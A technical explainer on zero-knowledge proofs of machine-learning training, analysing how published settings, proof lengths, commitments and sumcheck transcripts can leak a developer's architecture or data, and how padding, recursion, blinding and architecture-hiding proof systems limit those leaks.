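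The public statement is close to a complete recipe for training the model. Developers usually find such settings by training many models and keeping the best one. A rival bank with data on its own borrowers could copy the recipe and skip that search. This would probably save it only a modest amount of work, because the best settings for one bank's data are not necessarily the best for another's.

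### Starting weights, batch order and arithmetic

Some parts of the training specification get less attention but affect the final weights just as directly.

If a lender could freely choose its starting weights and keep them secret, it could start with the model it wanted to end up with and take training steps too small to change it much. Garg and colleagues avoid this by making the starting weights public. In ZkAudit, training starts from either random weights or a public model that someone else trained.

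If the developer starts from a public model, everyone learns which model it was. Part of the finished model may also become public, because ZkAudit allows a developer to freeze some layers, leaving their weights unchanged during training. Anyone can look up those weights in the original model.

A dishonest developer could search for an order of the training records that steers the model in some direction. Garg and colleagues have the developer commit to a secret shuffling order. ZkAudit derives the order from public random bits, so the developer cannot choose it, but observers can presumably work out which commitments went into which batch. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a system that picks records at random for each batch and hides which ones it picked.

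The verifier also needs to know how the developer rounded its numbers. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues give an example using softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities. The correct answers are ⅓ and ⅔, but with three digits after the point and a careless order of operations, rounding turns them into ¼ and ½. Even the choice between rounding down and rounding to the nearest value changed the accuracy of their trained models by up to 11%.

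Many systems also replace curved functions with straight lines, which are easier to prove. In the lender's example, the simplified $f$ turned a weighted sum of −0.2 into a default probability of 0.3, whereas the standard logistic function gives 0.45. Had the lender trained with the logistic function, the new weight would have been about −0.3725 instead of −0.365. ZKBoost uses a similar approximation. zkDL's activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. It needs no approximation because Sun and colleagues found an efficient way to prove it exactly.

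A competitor gains little from learning these numerical details, though they may show which proof system the developer used. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) objects to fixed-point arithmetic for a different reason. Large models normally train in floating point, so a fixed-point proof covers a different computation from the one the hardware ran.

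The table compares what each system makes public. Most of the training recipe is missing for zkLLMPoT, Liang and colleagues' evaluation proof, because the proof does not cover the training run.

| System | Architecture | Steps | Records | Other settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Public: logistic regression with a stated number of columns | Public, and visible in the proof length | Follows from the steps, batch size and number of passes | Learning rate, batch size and starting weights public; order committed |
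| zkDL, by Sun and colleagues | Agreed in advance | Agreed in advance | At most the steps times the batch size | Optimisation algorithm and learning rates agreed in advance |
| ZkAudit, by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | Public | Visible in the number of proofs, if there is one per batch | One public commitment each | Random or public starting model; order from public random bits |
| Kaizen, by Abbaszadeh and colleagues | Public; also affects the proof length | No effect on the proof length | No effect on the proof length | Mini-batch gradient descent |
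| zkLLMPoT, by Liang and colleagues | Public | Outside the claim | Training data outside the claim | Test sequences, scoring rule and number scale public |
| ZKBoost, by Melissaris and colleagues | Number and maximum depth of trees public, shape hidden | One round per tree, so public | Public | Columns, bins, learning rate and regularisers public; starting score committed |

### Settings that depend on the data

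The definition of zero knowledge takes the training algorithm as given, but developers often choose the settings after looking at the data. If the lender chooses its settings by applying a rule $S$ to the data, the verifier learns $S(\text{data})$ before the proof begins, and the zero-knowledge guarantee does not cover it.

Early stopping is a common example. The lender sets aside some borrowers' records, tests the model on them every 100 steps, and stops training when the results no longer improve. If it stops after 4,300 steps, publishing that number reveals something about its borrowers. Publishing a tuned learning rate does too, since the value is the one that worked best on the lender's data.

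These facts usually carry very little information. A step count chosen from 1,000 possibilities conveys at most $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits, and a learning rate chosen from five candidates conveys at most 2.3 bits. That is far too little to reconstruct a dataset, but it can be enough to answer a yes-or-no question about one person.

Suppose an observer knows the random seed and every other borrower's record, but is unsure whether a certain woman's record was included. The observer could repeat the training with and without her record. If one run stops after 4,300 steps and the other after 4,500, the public step count reveals whether her record was used. Few real observers know that much, but the proof's zero-knowledge property would not prevent this inference.

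Numbers calculated directly from the data can leak far more than settings picked from a short list. XGBoost starts from a base score, which in ZKBoost is

$$z_0 = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the proportion of records with the label 1. For the lender, that is the share of borrowers who defaulted. If the lender published a base score of −1.26, anyone could solve the equation and find a default rate of about 22%. With 30,001 records, that means roughly 6,630 defaults, give or take 26 because of the rounding. Four digits after the point would be enough to give the exact number. Melissaris and colleagues avoid this by having the prover commit to the base score and prove that it fits the committed labels.

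Publishing the boundaries of the bins would pose a similar risk. ZKBoost divides each column into bins of equal width, so a list of boundaries for the income column would reveal the lowest and highest incomes in the dataset. The protocol makes only the number of bins public and has the prover show that it calculated the boundaries correctly.

Numerical precision can also depend on the data. In Garg and colleagues' protocol, the developer chooses $m$, the number of binary digits after the point, and a bound $M$ such that no number $x$ in the training run exceeds

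$$|x| \le 2^{M-m}$$

The verifier needs these values to check that the random masks in the proof come from the right range. If a lender left incomes in euros and published $m = 20$ and $M = 40$, everyone would know that no borrower earned more than about €1.05 million. A tighter bound would reveal more about the highest earner.

Developers have a financial reason to keep such margins small. When Waiwitlikhit and colleagues raised the precision of an image classifier one bit at a time, the time to prove a training step on a single image rose from 47.5 seconds to 87.8, 167.0 and 328.3. Anyone paying for that computation will be tempted to use the lowest precision their data allow, so the published precision then reflects the data. Rescaling every column to a standard range first would mostly remove the problem, if the lender did not publish the scaling factors.

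A lender that fixed all its settings before looking at its data would avoid these leaks but might end up with a worse model. Choosing settings from a few conventional values limits the leaks with less risk to the model's quality.

### What the verifier needs in principle

Few verifiers need the exact value of every setting. To rule out the learning-rate trick, for example, the lender could commit to its learning rate and prove that it lies between 0.001 and 0.1. For the number of steps or records, proving a minimum may be enough. The verifier must know which training procedures are acceptable and have proof that the developer used one of them.

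The same reasoning applies to architecture. Cong, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations*, say that proofs depend on a known architecture because the field lacks tools, in particular a compact way to commit to an entire neural network and a framework that handles different types of model. They present a design meant to supply both. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* similarly binds the developer to its hyperparameters, so the proof fails if the developer changes one, but the system is meant to reveal only short digests, budgets and the fact that the training complied with a policy.

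Designers publish the architecture and sizes largely because this makes proofs more efficient. A circuit built for one particular network contains no unnecessary equations. The merging in zkDL also depends on the prover and verifier both knowing how the layers and steps repeat.

A design that hides one item can still reveal others. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that a developer keep its architecture private and publish only a hash that combines the architecture, the data and the starting weights. But at every training step, their design also adds hashes of six arrays per layer to a public chain, so observers could count the steps. If the developer posted each hash separately, observers could also divide the number of hashes per step by six to find the number of layers, which is part of the private architecture.

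Sometimes a proof must disclose something to answer the verifier's question. The EU's AI Act, for example, uses a threshold of about $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks. A proof that a training run stayed below this threshold necessarily reveals that fact, but the developer need not publish the step count or model size.

In other cases the verifier has good reason to want the exact specification. The lender's regulator is checking whether the lender followed its own documented procedure, so a proof that it followed some acceptable procedure would not be enough. A customer who only wants to know that the lender didn't invent the model by hand could accept that weaker proof, which would let the lender keep the number of borrowers and most of its training recipe secret.

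## Ways to hide the architecture and the sizes

To offer that weaker proof, the lender has to keep its architecture and sizes out of the public equations and prevent the proof's length from revealing them. The simplest way to do this needs no new cryptography.

### Padding to a public bound

Padding adds dummy material until a size reaches a public bound. Suppose the lender has records of 180,000 borrowers and announces only that it has at most 262,144. It fills the remaining 82,144 rows with zeros. In logistic regression, each record changes the weights by an amount proportional to its own entries, so a row of zeros doesn't change them.

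With batches of 1,024, the real records fill 175 batches and 800 rows of the next one. The last 80 batches contain only zeros and leave the weights unchanged. The mixed batch moves the weights 78% as far as a batch of 800 normally would, because the formula divides by 1,024 instead of 800.

The dummy batches take as long to prove as real ones. Garg and colleagues needed about 70 minutes for 262,144 records. If the time is proportional to the number of batches, proving only the 176 batches with real records would take about 48 minutes, so hiding the number of borrowers adds 22 minutes, or 45%.

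This layout assumes the lender chooses the order of its records. If public random bits scatter the dummy rows, the average batch contains about 703 real borrowers and moves the weights 31% less than a batch of 703 should. The lender could raise its learning rate to compensate, but a published rate of 0.146 instead of the usual 0.1 would reveal the proportion of dummies.

Padding a size to the next power of two increases the work by less than a factor of two. If the lender's data grew by 10% a year, its public bound would change only about once every seven years. When the bound changed, though, a rival would learn the number of borrowers fairly precisely, because that number would have just passed the old bound.

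Dummy training steps work in much the same way. The proof includes a secret switch $s_j$ for each step, which must be 0 or 1:

$$w_j = w_{j-1} - s_j \cdot \text{update}_j$$

A step with the switch at 0 changes nothing but takes as long to prove as any other. Kaizen takes 22 minutes to prove each step, so padding a run from 600 steps to 1,000 would add about six days.

Neural networks take more computation to pad. A developer can widen a layer with dummy neurons whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero. In a plain ReLU network, training leaves those weights at zero. But widening a 700-by-700 layer to 1,024 by 1,024 more than doubles its weights, from 490,000 to about 1.05 million. To hide each layer's type too, the developer must include every candidate type at every position and select one with secret switches. With four candidates that each take the same amount of computation, the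 work would quadruple.

Padding also makes it harder for verifiers to measure computing power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could account for chip time it had spent on something else by declaring computations it never ran.

### Recursion and the step counter

In a recursive proof like Kaizen's, each new proof confirms one training step and the validity of the previous proof. Checking a proof takes a fixed amount of computation, so the equations for each step are the same size at step 10 and step 10,000, and the final proof doesn't get longer as the number of steps grows.

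The same technique works across the layers of a network. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, a 2025 paper, uses it to prove single predictions. The proof's size doesn't depend on the model's depth, which removes one clue about the architecture, but the verifier may still need to know the architecture to check the proof.

For training, the remaining clue is usually the step number $t$, which the verifier normally needs. The developer can hide $t$ with one more layer of recursion, by making a final proof that it knows a number $t$ between, say, 500 and 5,000 and a valid proof for $t$ steps. Both are part of the witness, so the verifier sees only the range. The final proof takes the same amount of computation whatever $t$ is, so this method needs far less computation than adding thousands of dummy steps.

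Dates can reveal some of the hidden information. If the developer commits to its data on 1 March and publishes the final proof on 11 March, an observer who knows that each step takes 22 minutes to prove can conclude that there were at most about 650 steps. The developer could prevent this by delaying publication.

### Turning the architecture into a secret input

Recursion hides how many times a computation was repeated, but hiding what the computation was requires a different method. The most developed methods apply to inference, where the developer proves that a committed model produced a certain output. They build on the rank-1 constraint system (R1CS), a standard way of writing computations as equations.

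In an R1CS, every equation says that one weighted sum times another equals a third. *zkVC* (2025) uses the example $y = (x_1 + w)(x_2 + w)$. The prover first lists all the values involved, with a 1 at the front for constants:

$$z = (1,\; x_1,\; x_2,\; w,\; y)$$

Three rows of coefficients then select the values for each sum:

$$a = (0,1,0,1,0), \qquad b = (0,0,1,1,0), \qquad c = (0,0,0,0,1)$$

Multiplying each row by $z$, entry by entry, and adding the results gives $x_1 + w$, $x_2 + w$ and $y$. If $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 3$ and $w = 4$, the equation is $6 \times 7 = 42$. A larger computation has many such equations, and their rows form three matrices, $A$, $B$ and $C$. The matrices describe how the computation combines the values in $z$, so adding a layer to a network or rerouting a connection changes the matrices.

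Ordinary systems keep $z$ secret and publish the matrices. To hide the architecture, the prover can commit to the matrices too, but it could then cheat by filling them with zeros. Every equation would become $0 \times 0 = 0$, and any output would pass. The prover therefore has to show that the hidden matrices describe a legitimate computation.

#### Parametrized R1CS

*Architecture-private Zero-knowledge Proof of Neural Networks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2025) addresses both parts of this problem for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. Its parametrized R1CS generalises R1CS to make an architecture easier to commit to. A second proof shows that the committed architecture is valid, using a functional relation, in which each input has exactly one correct output. The all-zero matrices would fail that test.

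Earlier proofs for these networks revealed the number and order of the layers, the size of the filters that scan the image, how far the filters move at each step, and any connections that skip layers. Guo and colleagues set out to hide all these details. When they proved 64 predictions of the image classifier VGG16 together, their prover was 30% slower than the fastest comparable system that reveals the architecture, and 2.3 times as fast as zkCNN, an older one.

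That overhead is small. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, expect a fundamental tension between efficiency and architecture privacy, because a prover that hides the structure has fewer chances to exploit it. The VGG16 result suggests that the tension can be mild, at least for one family of networks and large batches. The relative overhead might be larger when predictions are proved one at a time, if the work of handling the hidden architecture doesn't shrink with the batch.

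#### Evalyn's proof of a proof

Evalyn, a 2025 design by Cong and colleagues for hiding architectures, represents a network as a graph of matrix operations. The prover starts with a claim about the network's output and reduces it, one operation at a time, to claims about the individual weight matrices. A verifier who saw this chain of reductions could read the architecture from it. The prover therefore keeps the chain secret and sends the verifier only a second proof, which shows that the prover has a valid chain.

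Cong and colleagues tested Evalyn on a network of 1,024 layers with about 1.07 billion parameters. One prediction took 3.5 seconds to compute and 2,091 seconds, or about 35 minutes, to prove on a 64-core cloud server. The proof was 99 kilobytes, and the verifier checked it in less than 0.2 seconds. Committing to the structure took another 12 minutes, and committing to the weights took 21.

The second proof took just over half of the proving time. It both hides the architecture and makes the result short, so hiding the architecture doesn't account for all of that time. The software ran this part without parallel processing, so it could be made faster.

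The proof length still depends slightly on the network's depth. A 16-layer version of the network produced a proof of about 87 kilobytes, and each doubling of the depth added roughly 2 kilobytes. An observer who knew the width of the layers could estimate the number of layers from the proof length. Padding the depth to a common bound would prevent this.

#### zkSMART

R1CS handles large matrices badly because it treats every number separately. Multiplying a list of 1,024 numbers by a secret 1,024-by-1,024 weight matrix takes over a million multiplications, each of which normally needs its own equation. *Structured Matrix Constraint Systems for Architecture-Hiding Succinct Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Networks* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a version of R1CS whose variables are entire matrices. The secret description of the architecture then grows with the number of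 matrices in the network instead of the number of entries in them. For the billion-parameter network above, the description has thousands of rows instead of a billion.

Their protocol, zkSMART, needs no proof of a proof, and they report that it is faster than Evalyn for deep networks. For $M$ matrices of size $n \times n$, its proving time and memory use grow in proportion to the number of weights, $n^2M$. Its proof size and checking time grow only with the logarithm of $nM$.

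#### From inference to training

Parametrized R1CS, Evalyn and zkSMART prove inference, and there seems to be no working proof of training that hides the architecture. Even the evaluation proof by Liang and colleagues makes the architecture public.

In principle, such proofs could extend to training, which consists largely of the same matrix operations as prediction. But for each matrix multiplication in a prediction, training needs two more to work backwards through the network and find the changes in the weights. If Evalyn's proving time tripled accordingly, a training step on one record would take about 1.7 hours to prove, and 1,000 such steps would take more than ten weeks. The prover would also have to show that every step used the same hidden architecture, for example by referring to a single commitment.

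### A private training specification

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way to hide a large language model's architecture during training. As in the methods above, the architecture becomes part of the witness, but the proof system is a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM). A zkVM runs an ordinary program and proves that it ran correctly, even if some of its inputs are secret.

In this design, the program is a public checker that is the same for every model. It reads a secret file that describes one complete training step: the layers, the optimiser, the batch size, the number formats, and how the computers divide up the work. The auditor sees only a hash of the file, which conceals the contents as long as nobody can guess them. The checker rejects any operation outside a fixed vocabulary, so the developer cannot submit a file that describes an empty computation.

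A check proceeds as follows:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the secret file, the data and the starting weights. During training, it publishes hashes of intermediate results.
2. Once those hashes are final, the auditor picks a training step and some random entries in its matrices.
3. The developer reruns that step on its own hardware and gives the relevant numbers to the zkVM as secret inputs.
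4. The checker confirms that the numbers match the published hashes, recalculates the chosen entries, and outputs a proof that everything agreed.

The recommended sample is 4,605 entries per matrix. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is at most about $0.99^{4605}$, or $10^{-20}$. Sampling steps gives much weaker assurance. If the auditor checks 1,000 steps out of 100,000, a developer that cheated in 1% of them has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of escaping detection, but one that cheated in a single step escapes 99% of the time. The private file is therefore only spot-checked, whereas a conventional proof of training covers every step.

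#### Estimates and measurements

Nobody has built the complete system, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured one part of its overhead. The checks require training to give exactly the same result when repeated, and enforcing this slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs by 1.6% to 8.2%.

The proving times and costs are estimates. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's open-weight model with 405 billion parameters, proving one full training step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost $14,000. A mixture of small and large checks over a whole run would cost about $326,000, or a third of a percent of a $100 million training budget.

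They estimate that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away and list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass of training in the floating-point formats that GPUs use, which they say nobody has done for a full language model. If they hit a fundamental obstacle there, they would have to redesign the protocol.

#### What the network shows

The developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a training run that never happened. To prevent this, the auditor installs a device called a tap on the cables between the developer's servers. The tap hashes the passing messages, and the developer has to show that its claimed calculations match them.

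This evidence exposes part of what the private file is meant to hide. The servers exchange messages at every step, so the auditor can count the steps. The amount of traffic is proportional to the number of layers, and the protocol publishes the training schedule. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept that outsiders can work out the number of layers and the model's approximate scale, and argue that the relevant regulations already require developers to disclose both.

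Message sizes could also reveal the width of a model's layers. Suppose two servers hold neighbouring layers of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and one sends the other a layer's output for 2,048 tokens (fragments of words). At two bytes per number, the output takes up 67 megabytes. An auditor who saw the size of the message and guessed the number of tokens could divide the size by that number, then by two bytes, to find that the layer is 16,384 numbers wide.

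The tap also handles the messages themselves, which include the weights in one common way of dividing a large model among servers. The developer therefore has to trust the auditor's tap to release only hashes. The zero-knowledge property covers only the proofs, and the security analysis does not consider a compromised tap.

#### The objection from Baker and colleagues

According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, Baker and colleagues judged zero-knowledge proofs impractical for verifying large training runs because the proofs would reveal the developer's architecture and multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. At that rate, verifying a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion.

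The private specification would partly answer the second objection. It could hide the layer types, the optimiser and the batch size, but not the depth, the number of steps or the approximate scale. The proof would need less computation mainly because it checks less. Sampling reduces the work of proving a step roughly a hundred-thousand-fold, and the auditor checks only some of the steps. Baker and colleagues' estimate may therefore still be about right for a proof that uses existing methods to check everything.

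### Proving the result instead of the run

A developer can also leave the training run out of the proof. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues have the prover show that its model is close to the best possible model for the committed data. The best model is the one with the lowest loss, a measure of how badly a model fits the data.

Nobody needs to find the best model to do this. Imagine the loss as a bowl and the model as a point on its side. At the bottom the slope is zero. If the bowl curves upwards everywhere by at least a known amount, the slope grows at a minimum rate with distance from the bottom, so a point with a very small slope must be close to it. In symbols, with $w$ for the model, $w^*$ for the best one and $L$ for the loss,

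$$\lVert w - w^* \rVert \le \frac{\lVert \nabla L(w) \rVert}{\lambda}$$

Here $\nabla L(w)$ is the slope, and $\lambda$ is the minimum curvature. A developer can guarantee that minimum with the common practice of adding a penalty for large weights, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$, to a bowl-shaped loss. If $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the slope is 0.001, the model's weights are at most 0.002 away from the best ones. For a borrower whose row of entries has length 1, the predicted probability of default would differ from the best model's by at most 0.05 percentage points.

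The prover calculates the slope once, over all the records, and proves that it is small enough. The verifier needs to know the loss function, $\lambda$ and the permitted distance. The check does not use the number of steps, the learning rate, the batch size, the starting weights or the random seed, so the lender can keep them secret. The number of records still affects the size of the proof, but padding works particularly well here because a row of zeros adds nothing to the slope and the formula does not divide by a batch size.

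The proof is also smaller, because it doesn't repeat the calculation for every step. The Boolean circuit, a version of the equations that works on single bits, was up to 246 times smaller than the one for a proof of the whole run. Ordinary arithmetic circuits were at most five times smaller.

Tan and colleagues also ignored the run because a developer can try many seeds and keep a favourable one. When they trained 1,000 models that differed only in the seed, they could reverse up to 13.4% of the predictions that a reference model had made with some confidence. All 1,000 models would have passed a conventional proof of training. A tight limit on the distance from the best model leaves a developer little room to do this.

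The method requires a bowl-shaped loss. The loss of an ordinary neural network has many valleys, so a slope of zero in one of them does not show that the model is close to the best possible model. Tan and colleagues point out that researchers have recast some neural networks, including certain transformers, as problems with a bowl-shaped loss, but Tan's team experimented only with logistic regression and support vector machines, another simple type of classifier.

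This proof also cannot settle a dispute about how the model was trained. If the lender's regulator wants to know whether the lender added noise during training to protect its borrowers, showing that the model is close to the best one does not answer the question, and the noise would tend to push the model further from the best one.

### Proving facts about a hidden specification

A verifier who cannot see the specification needs proofs of whatever it would have looked up there. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the developer can commit before training to a maximum number of arithmetic operations, a maximum number of steps, a type of training, or a filter for the data. To enforce the limit on operations, the checker calculates the number of operations in each step from the secret file, adds it to a running total, and confirms that the total is still below the maximum.

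The running total is public in this design, which discloses more than the promise requires. Suppose it rises by $3.8 \times 10^{19}$ operations per step. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for every token, so a rival who guessed that each step used 16 million tokens could estimate that the model has about 400 billion parameters. The developer could avoid this by committing to the total and proving only that it is below the maximum. The maximum can also reveal the developer's plans if the developer sets it just above what it intends to use, but a legal threshold such as $10^{25}$ operations does not.

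Some facts are hard to prove without disclosing others. A developer might declare fewer training steps than it ran to appear to be below a compute threshold. The auditor would catch this by comparing the declared number of steps with the number visible in the network traffic, so it needs to know both. In this design, hiding the number of steps would weaken the evidence about how much compute the developer used.

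Other facts concern the form of the training algorithm. Baker and colleagues describe a program that looks like training code but simply overwrites the weights with values hidden in the data. As a defence, they suggest checking that the code has the structure of gradient descent:

$$W_{i+1} = W_i + u(g_1, \ldots, g_i)$$

Each $g_i$ must be the gradient of a loss on a batch of data, and $u$ must be a simple rule, such as one that fits in 10,000 characters of code. This check would run inside secure hardware to keep the code confidential, but a zero-knowledge proof could in principle prove the same things.

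Totals over the data are easier to handle. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes a system that can disclose rough counts, such as how many records are subject to export controls, without revealing which records they are. Anyone can add the system's commitments together to get a commitment to the total, which the developer can open without opening the individual ones.

The verifier has to think of every fact that matters, because a hidden specification can contain anything the proof does not exclude. Suppose the lender's regulator accepts a padded proof for at most 262,144 borrowers and forgets to ask for a minimum. The lender could then train its model on 12 borrowers and 262,132 rows of zeros and still produce a valid proof. To rule this out, the lender would have to secretly mark each row as real or dummy, prove that every row marked as real contains data, and prove that at least,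 say, 100,000 rows are marked as real.

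## Leaks through commitments and proof transcripts

Padding and recursion hide a size only if the commitments and the proof don't leak anything themselves. Zero knowledge requires a transcript that a simulator could have produced without the secrets, and an implementation can fail this requirement by leaving out a single random number.

### Guessing what a hash contains

Many systems use hashes as commitments. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value, often 256 bits, that looks random. Working backwards from the value to the file is impractical. But the function is public and always gives the same output for the same file, so anyone can hash a guess and check whether the result matches the commitment.

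Borrowers' records are easy to guess. Suppose each one contains an income of up to 200 and a debt of up to 100 (both in thousands of euros), between 0 and 12 missed payments, and a label for default. That allows about 520,000 possible records. If the lender published a plain hash of each borrower's record, a rival could hash every possible record on a laptop in about a second and reconstruct the entire table.

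Equal records also have equal hashes. In the padding example, the lender hid the number of borrowers, 180,000, by adding 82,144 rows of zeros. With plain hashes, the published list would contain the same value 82,144 times, and anyone could subtract that count from the length of the list to get the number of borrowers.

The lender can prevent both leaks by hashing each record together with its own blinding value, or salt, which is a random 256-bit number that the lender keeps secret. A rival would then have to guess this number as well as the record, which is infeasible. If all rows shared one blinding value, identical rows would again have identical hashes, and opening a single record would expose all the others to guessing.

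### Blinding in two published designs

In ZkAudit, the developer posts one commitment per record. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues assume a hiding commitment scheme but suggest implementing it by publishing hashes of the data and weights. In their appendix, they add a random salt to the weights to stop dictionary attacks, in which an attacker works through a list of guesses, but they don't mention a salt for the records. In their security proof, they describe the hash of the weights as the only public information from training, which overlooks the posted record commitments. A programmer who followed the appendix literally would leave the borrowers' records open to dictionary attacks.

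Blinding can also help a dishonest developer cheat. In a variant of ZkAudit without public random bits, the developer derives the shuffling order from a hash of all the record commitments, so it could try thousands of blinding values and keep the ones that produce the order it prefers.

The private training specification proposed by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues has a similar gap. Before training, the developer publishes

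$$h = H\big(H(\text{spec}) \,\|\, R(\text{data}) \,\|\, R(w_0)\big)$$

where $H$ is a hash function, $\|$ joins values end to end, and $w_0$ is the starting weights. $R$ is the root of a Merkle tree, which the developer builds by hashing values in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until only one value remains. The formula contains no blinding value.

The specification file includes the random seeds for training, and a long secret seed would prevent guessing just as well, but developers often use short or conventional seeds, such as 42. A graphics card can try all 4.3 billion values of a 32-bit seed within minutes. A guesser would also need to get every other field of the file exactly right, including the software versions and how the computers divide the work, so the attack is most useful to someone who has already seen most of the file, such as a former employee.

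The roots for the data and starting weights are also public in this design. If the developer started from a public model or used a public dataset in a standard format, anyone could compute the same root and recognise it. The proposal's security analysis does use a secret key for the hashes of network traffic, because an auditor might otherwise guess plausible traffic patterns and test them against the hashes. Protecting the specification would take only one extra random number in the formula.

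### What repeated commitments connect

If the lender's proofs for a mortgage model and a credit-card model refer to the same dataset commitment, everyone learns that both models used the same data, even if the commitment is perfectly blinded. A regulator may want to know this, but the lender may not want its competitors to know. The lender could make a new commitment to the data for each model and prove only to the regulator that the two commitments have the same contents.

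Using fresh commitments can add a lot of proving time. The protocol of Garg and colleagues has a phase that checks only the data, and a developer can reuse this phase when it trains a different model. In their test, the phase took 3,690 of the 4,208 seconds of measured proving time. Reusing it would save the lender about an hour per model but would link the models to each other.

Lists of record commitments reveal more over time. If the lender posts a new list each quarter and keeps the old blinding values, observers can count the records it added, removed or changed. If exactly one commitment disappears in the week after a borrower demands the deletion of her data, observers can guess which one was hers.

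A changed Merkle root shows only that something in the tree changed. But to prove that a record is in the tree, the lender normally reveals the hashes next to the path from that record to the root. An observer who compares these hashes between two versions of the tree can narrow down where the change occurred. If the records are unblinded, one of these hashes is the plain hash of the neighbouring record, so the observer can guess that record's contents and check the guess against the hash. The lender can avoid these leaks by choosing new blinding values and reshuffling the records for each version, or by keeping the path and these hashes inside a zero-knowledge proof.

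### Checking training data against a bank's records

Some audits depend on links between commitments. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026), a master's thesis at TU Delft, considers a bank that suspects a company of training a model on stolen customer records. The bank wants to prove this to an auditor without showing anyone the records.

The bank first publishes a commitment to its whole set of records. The company publishes a separate commitment to each of its training records before training. The bank then gives the auditor a proof for each of the company's commitments, showing whether the record is in the bank's set. The company also supplies a proof of training.

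#### Zero-knowledge sets

For its own commitment, the bank uses a zero-knowledge set, a construction by Micali, Rabin and Kilian. It lets the bank prove whether a given item is in the set without revealing anything about the other items. An ordinary Merkle tree can't easily do this because its proofs expose neighbouring hashes.

The construction uses a tree with $2^{128}$ possible positions, and each item's hash determines its position. The bank can't build a tree of that size, so it builds only the branches that lead to its own records. It places a commitment with a trapdoor at the start of each empty branch. The trapdoor is a secret that lets the bank open the commitment to any contents. If the auditor asks about an item in an empty branch, the bank fills in the missing path and shows an empty position at the end. The commitments on the way to real records have no trapdoor, so the bank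 can't pretend that those records are missing.

In Sharma's tests, a membership proof was about 20 kilobytes regardless of how many records the bank had. For every mixture tested, the system correctly sorted 4,096 training records into those from the bank and those from elsewhere.

#### The company's side is less private

The bank and the company must compute the same commitment for the same record without communicating, so the design leaves out blinding and, in effect, relies on the guessing attack. The bank can compare its own records with the company's public list before any audit begins. A data broker or anyone else with a list of likely records can do the same. The zero-knowledge set protects the bank's data but not the company's.

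These commitments leak more than hashes do because they preserve arithmetic. For a record with entries $v_0, \dots, v_d$, the commitment works out to

$$C = v_0 G_0 + v_1 G_1 + \dots + v_d G_d$$

The $G$s are fixed public points on an elliptic curve, and anyone can add and subtract them. If two records are identical except for one missed payment, their commitments differ by a fixed multiple of the point for that column. An observer can search the list for such pairs without guessing the contents of any record.

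Adding a term $rH$, with a secret random $r$ and another public point $H$, would make each commitment uniformly random and hide all of this. Sharma acknowledges the risk for easily guessed records and proposes blinded commitments as a next step, but also explains that random commitments would no longer match the bank's, so the check would fail. A blinded version would need a different way to compare records.

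Exact matching also makes the check easy to evade. A company that changed one bill in each stolen record by a dollar would get different commitments, and the check would find no overlap.

### Partial sums in the transcript

A proof's messages can leak secrets even if the commitments are sound. Sharma's proof of training and Kaizen both rely on sumcheck, a protocol that lets a verifier confirm the total of a long list without adding it up.

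Suppose the secrets are 3, 5, 2 and 7, and the prover claims that they add up to 17. It arranges them in two rows, with 3 and 5 above 2 and 7. The exchange then goes as follows:

1. The prover sends the sum of each row, 8 and 9. The verifier checks that they add up to 17.
2. The verifier sends a random number, say 4. The prover multiplies the first row by 1 − 4 = −3 and the second by 4, adds them together, and sends the result, −1 and 13.
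3. The verifier checks that these add up to −3 × 8 + 4 × 9 = 12. Another random number combines them into a single value, which the verifier checks against the commitment.

The first message reveals two partial sums. After the second, only two lists of non-negative whole numbers fit what the verifier has seen: 3, 5, 2, 7 and 7, 1, 5, 4.

To prevent this, the prover adds a random mask that sums to zero. With the mask 6, −9, 4, −1, the list becomes 9, −4, 6, 6. The total is still 17, but the first message is now 5 and 12. Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a large prime and choose the mask from the whole range, so every pair of numbers that adds up to 17 is equally likely.

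The prover must commit to the mask before it sees any random challenges, or it could choose a mask that hides a false total. The verifier also needs evidence that the mask sums to zero, because a mask that summed to 5 would shift the total by 5. In one common solution, the prover can use any mask $R$ but must state its sum $S$. The verifier then picks a random $\rho$, and the prover shows that the secrets plus $\rho R$ add up to the claimed total plus $\rho S$. A false total would pass for at most one value of $\rho$.

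Each sumcheck needs a fresh mask. If the prover used the same mask for a second list (4, 4, 1 and 6), its first message would be 5 and 10. Subtracting that from the earlier message gives 0 and 2, the true differences between the two lists' row sums.

#### The final check

Masking the messages does not protect the last step, where the verifier compares a value with the commitment. In Sharma's protocol, the auditor needs a weighted sum of each column of the training data to make this comparison. The trainer reveals this sum unmasked at three random points per column in every training step.

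Each of these sums is a linear equation in the column's entries, with weights the auditor knows. The data stay the same throughout training, so each step adds equations in the same unknowns. With 256 records, the largest number in Sharma's benchmarks of the training proof, the auditor would have 258 equations per column after 86 steps, enough to solve for every borrower's entry. A run of 100 steps on 30,000 records would give only 300 equations per column, too few to solve this way. Even then, the auditor could use a single sum to test a guess about a whole column.

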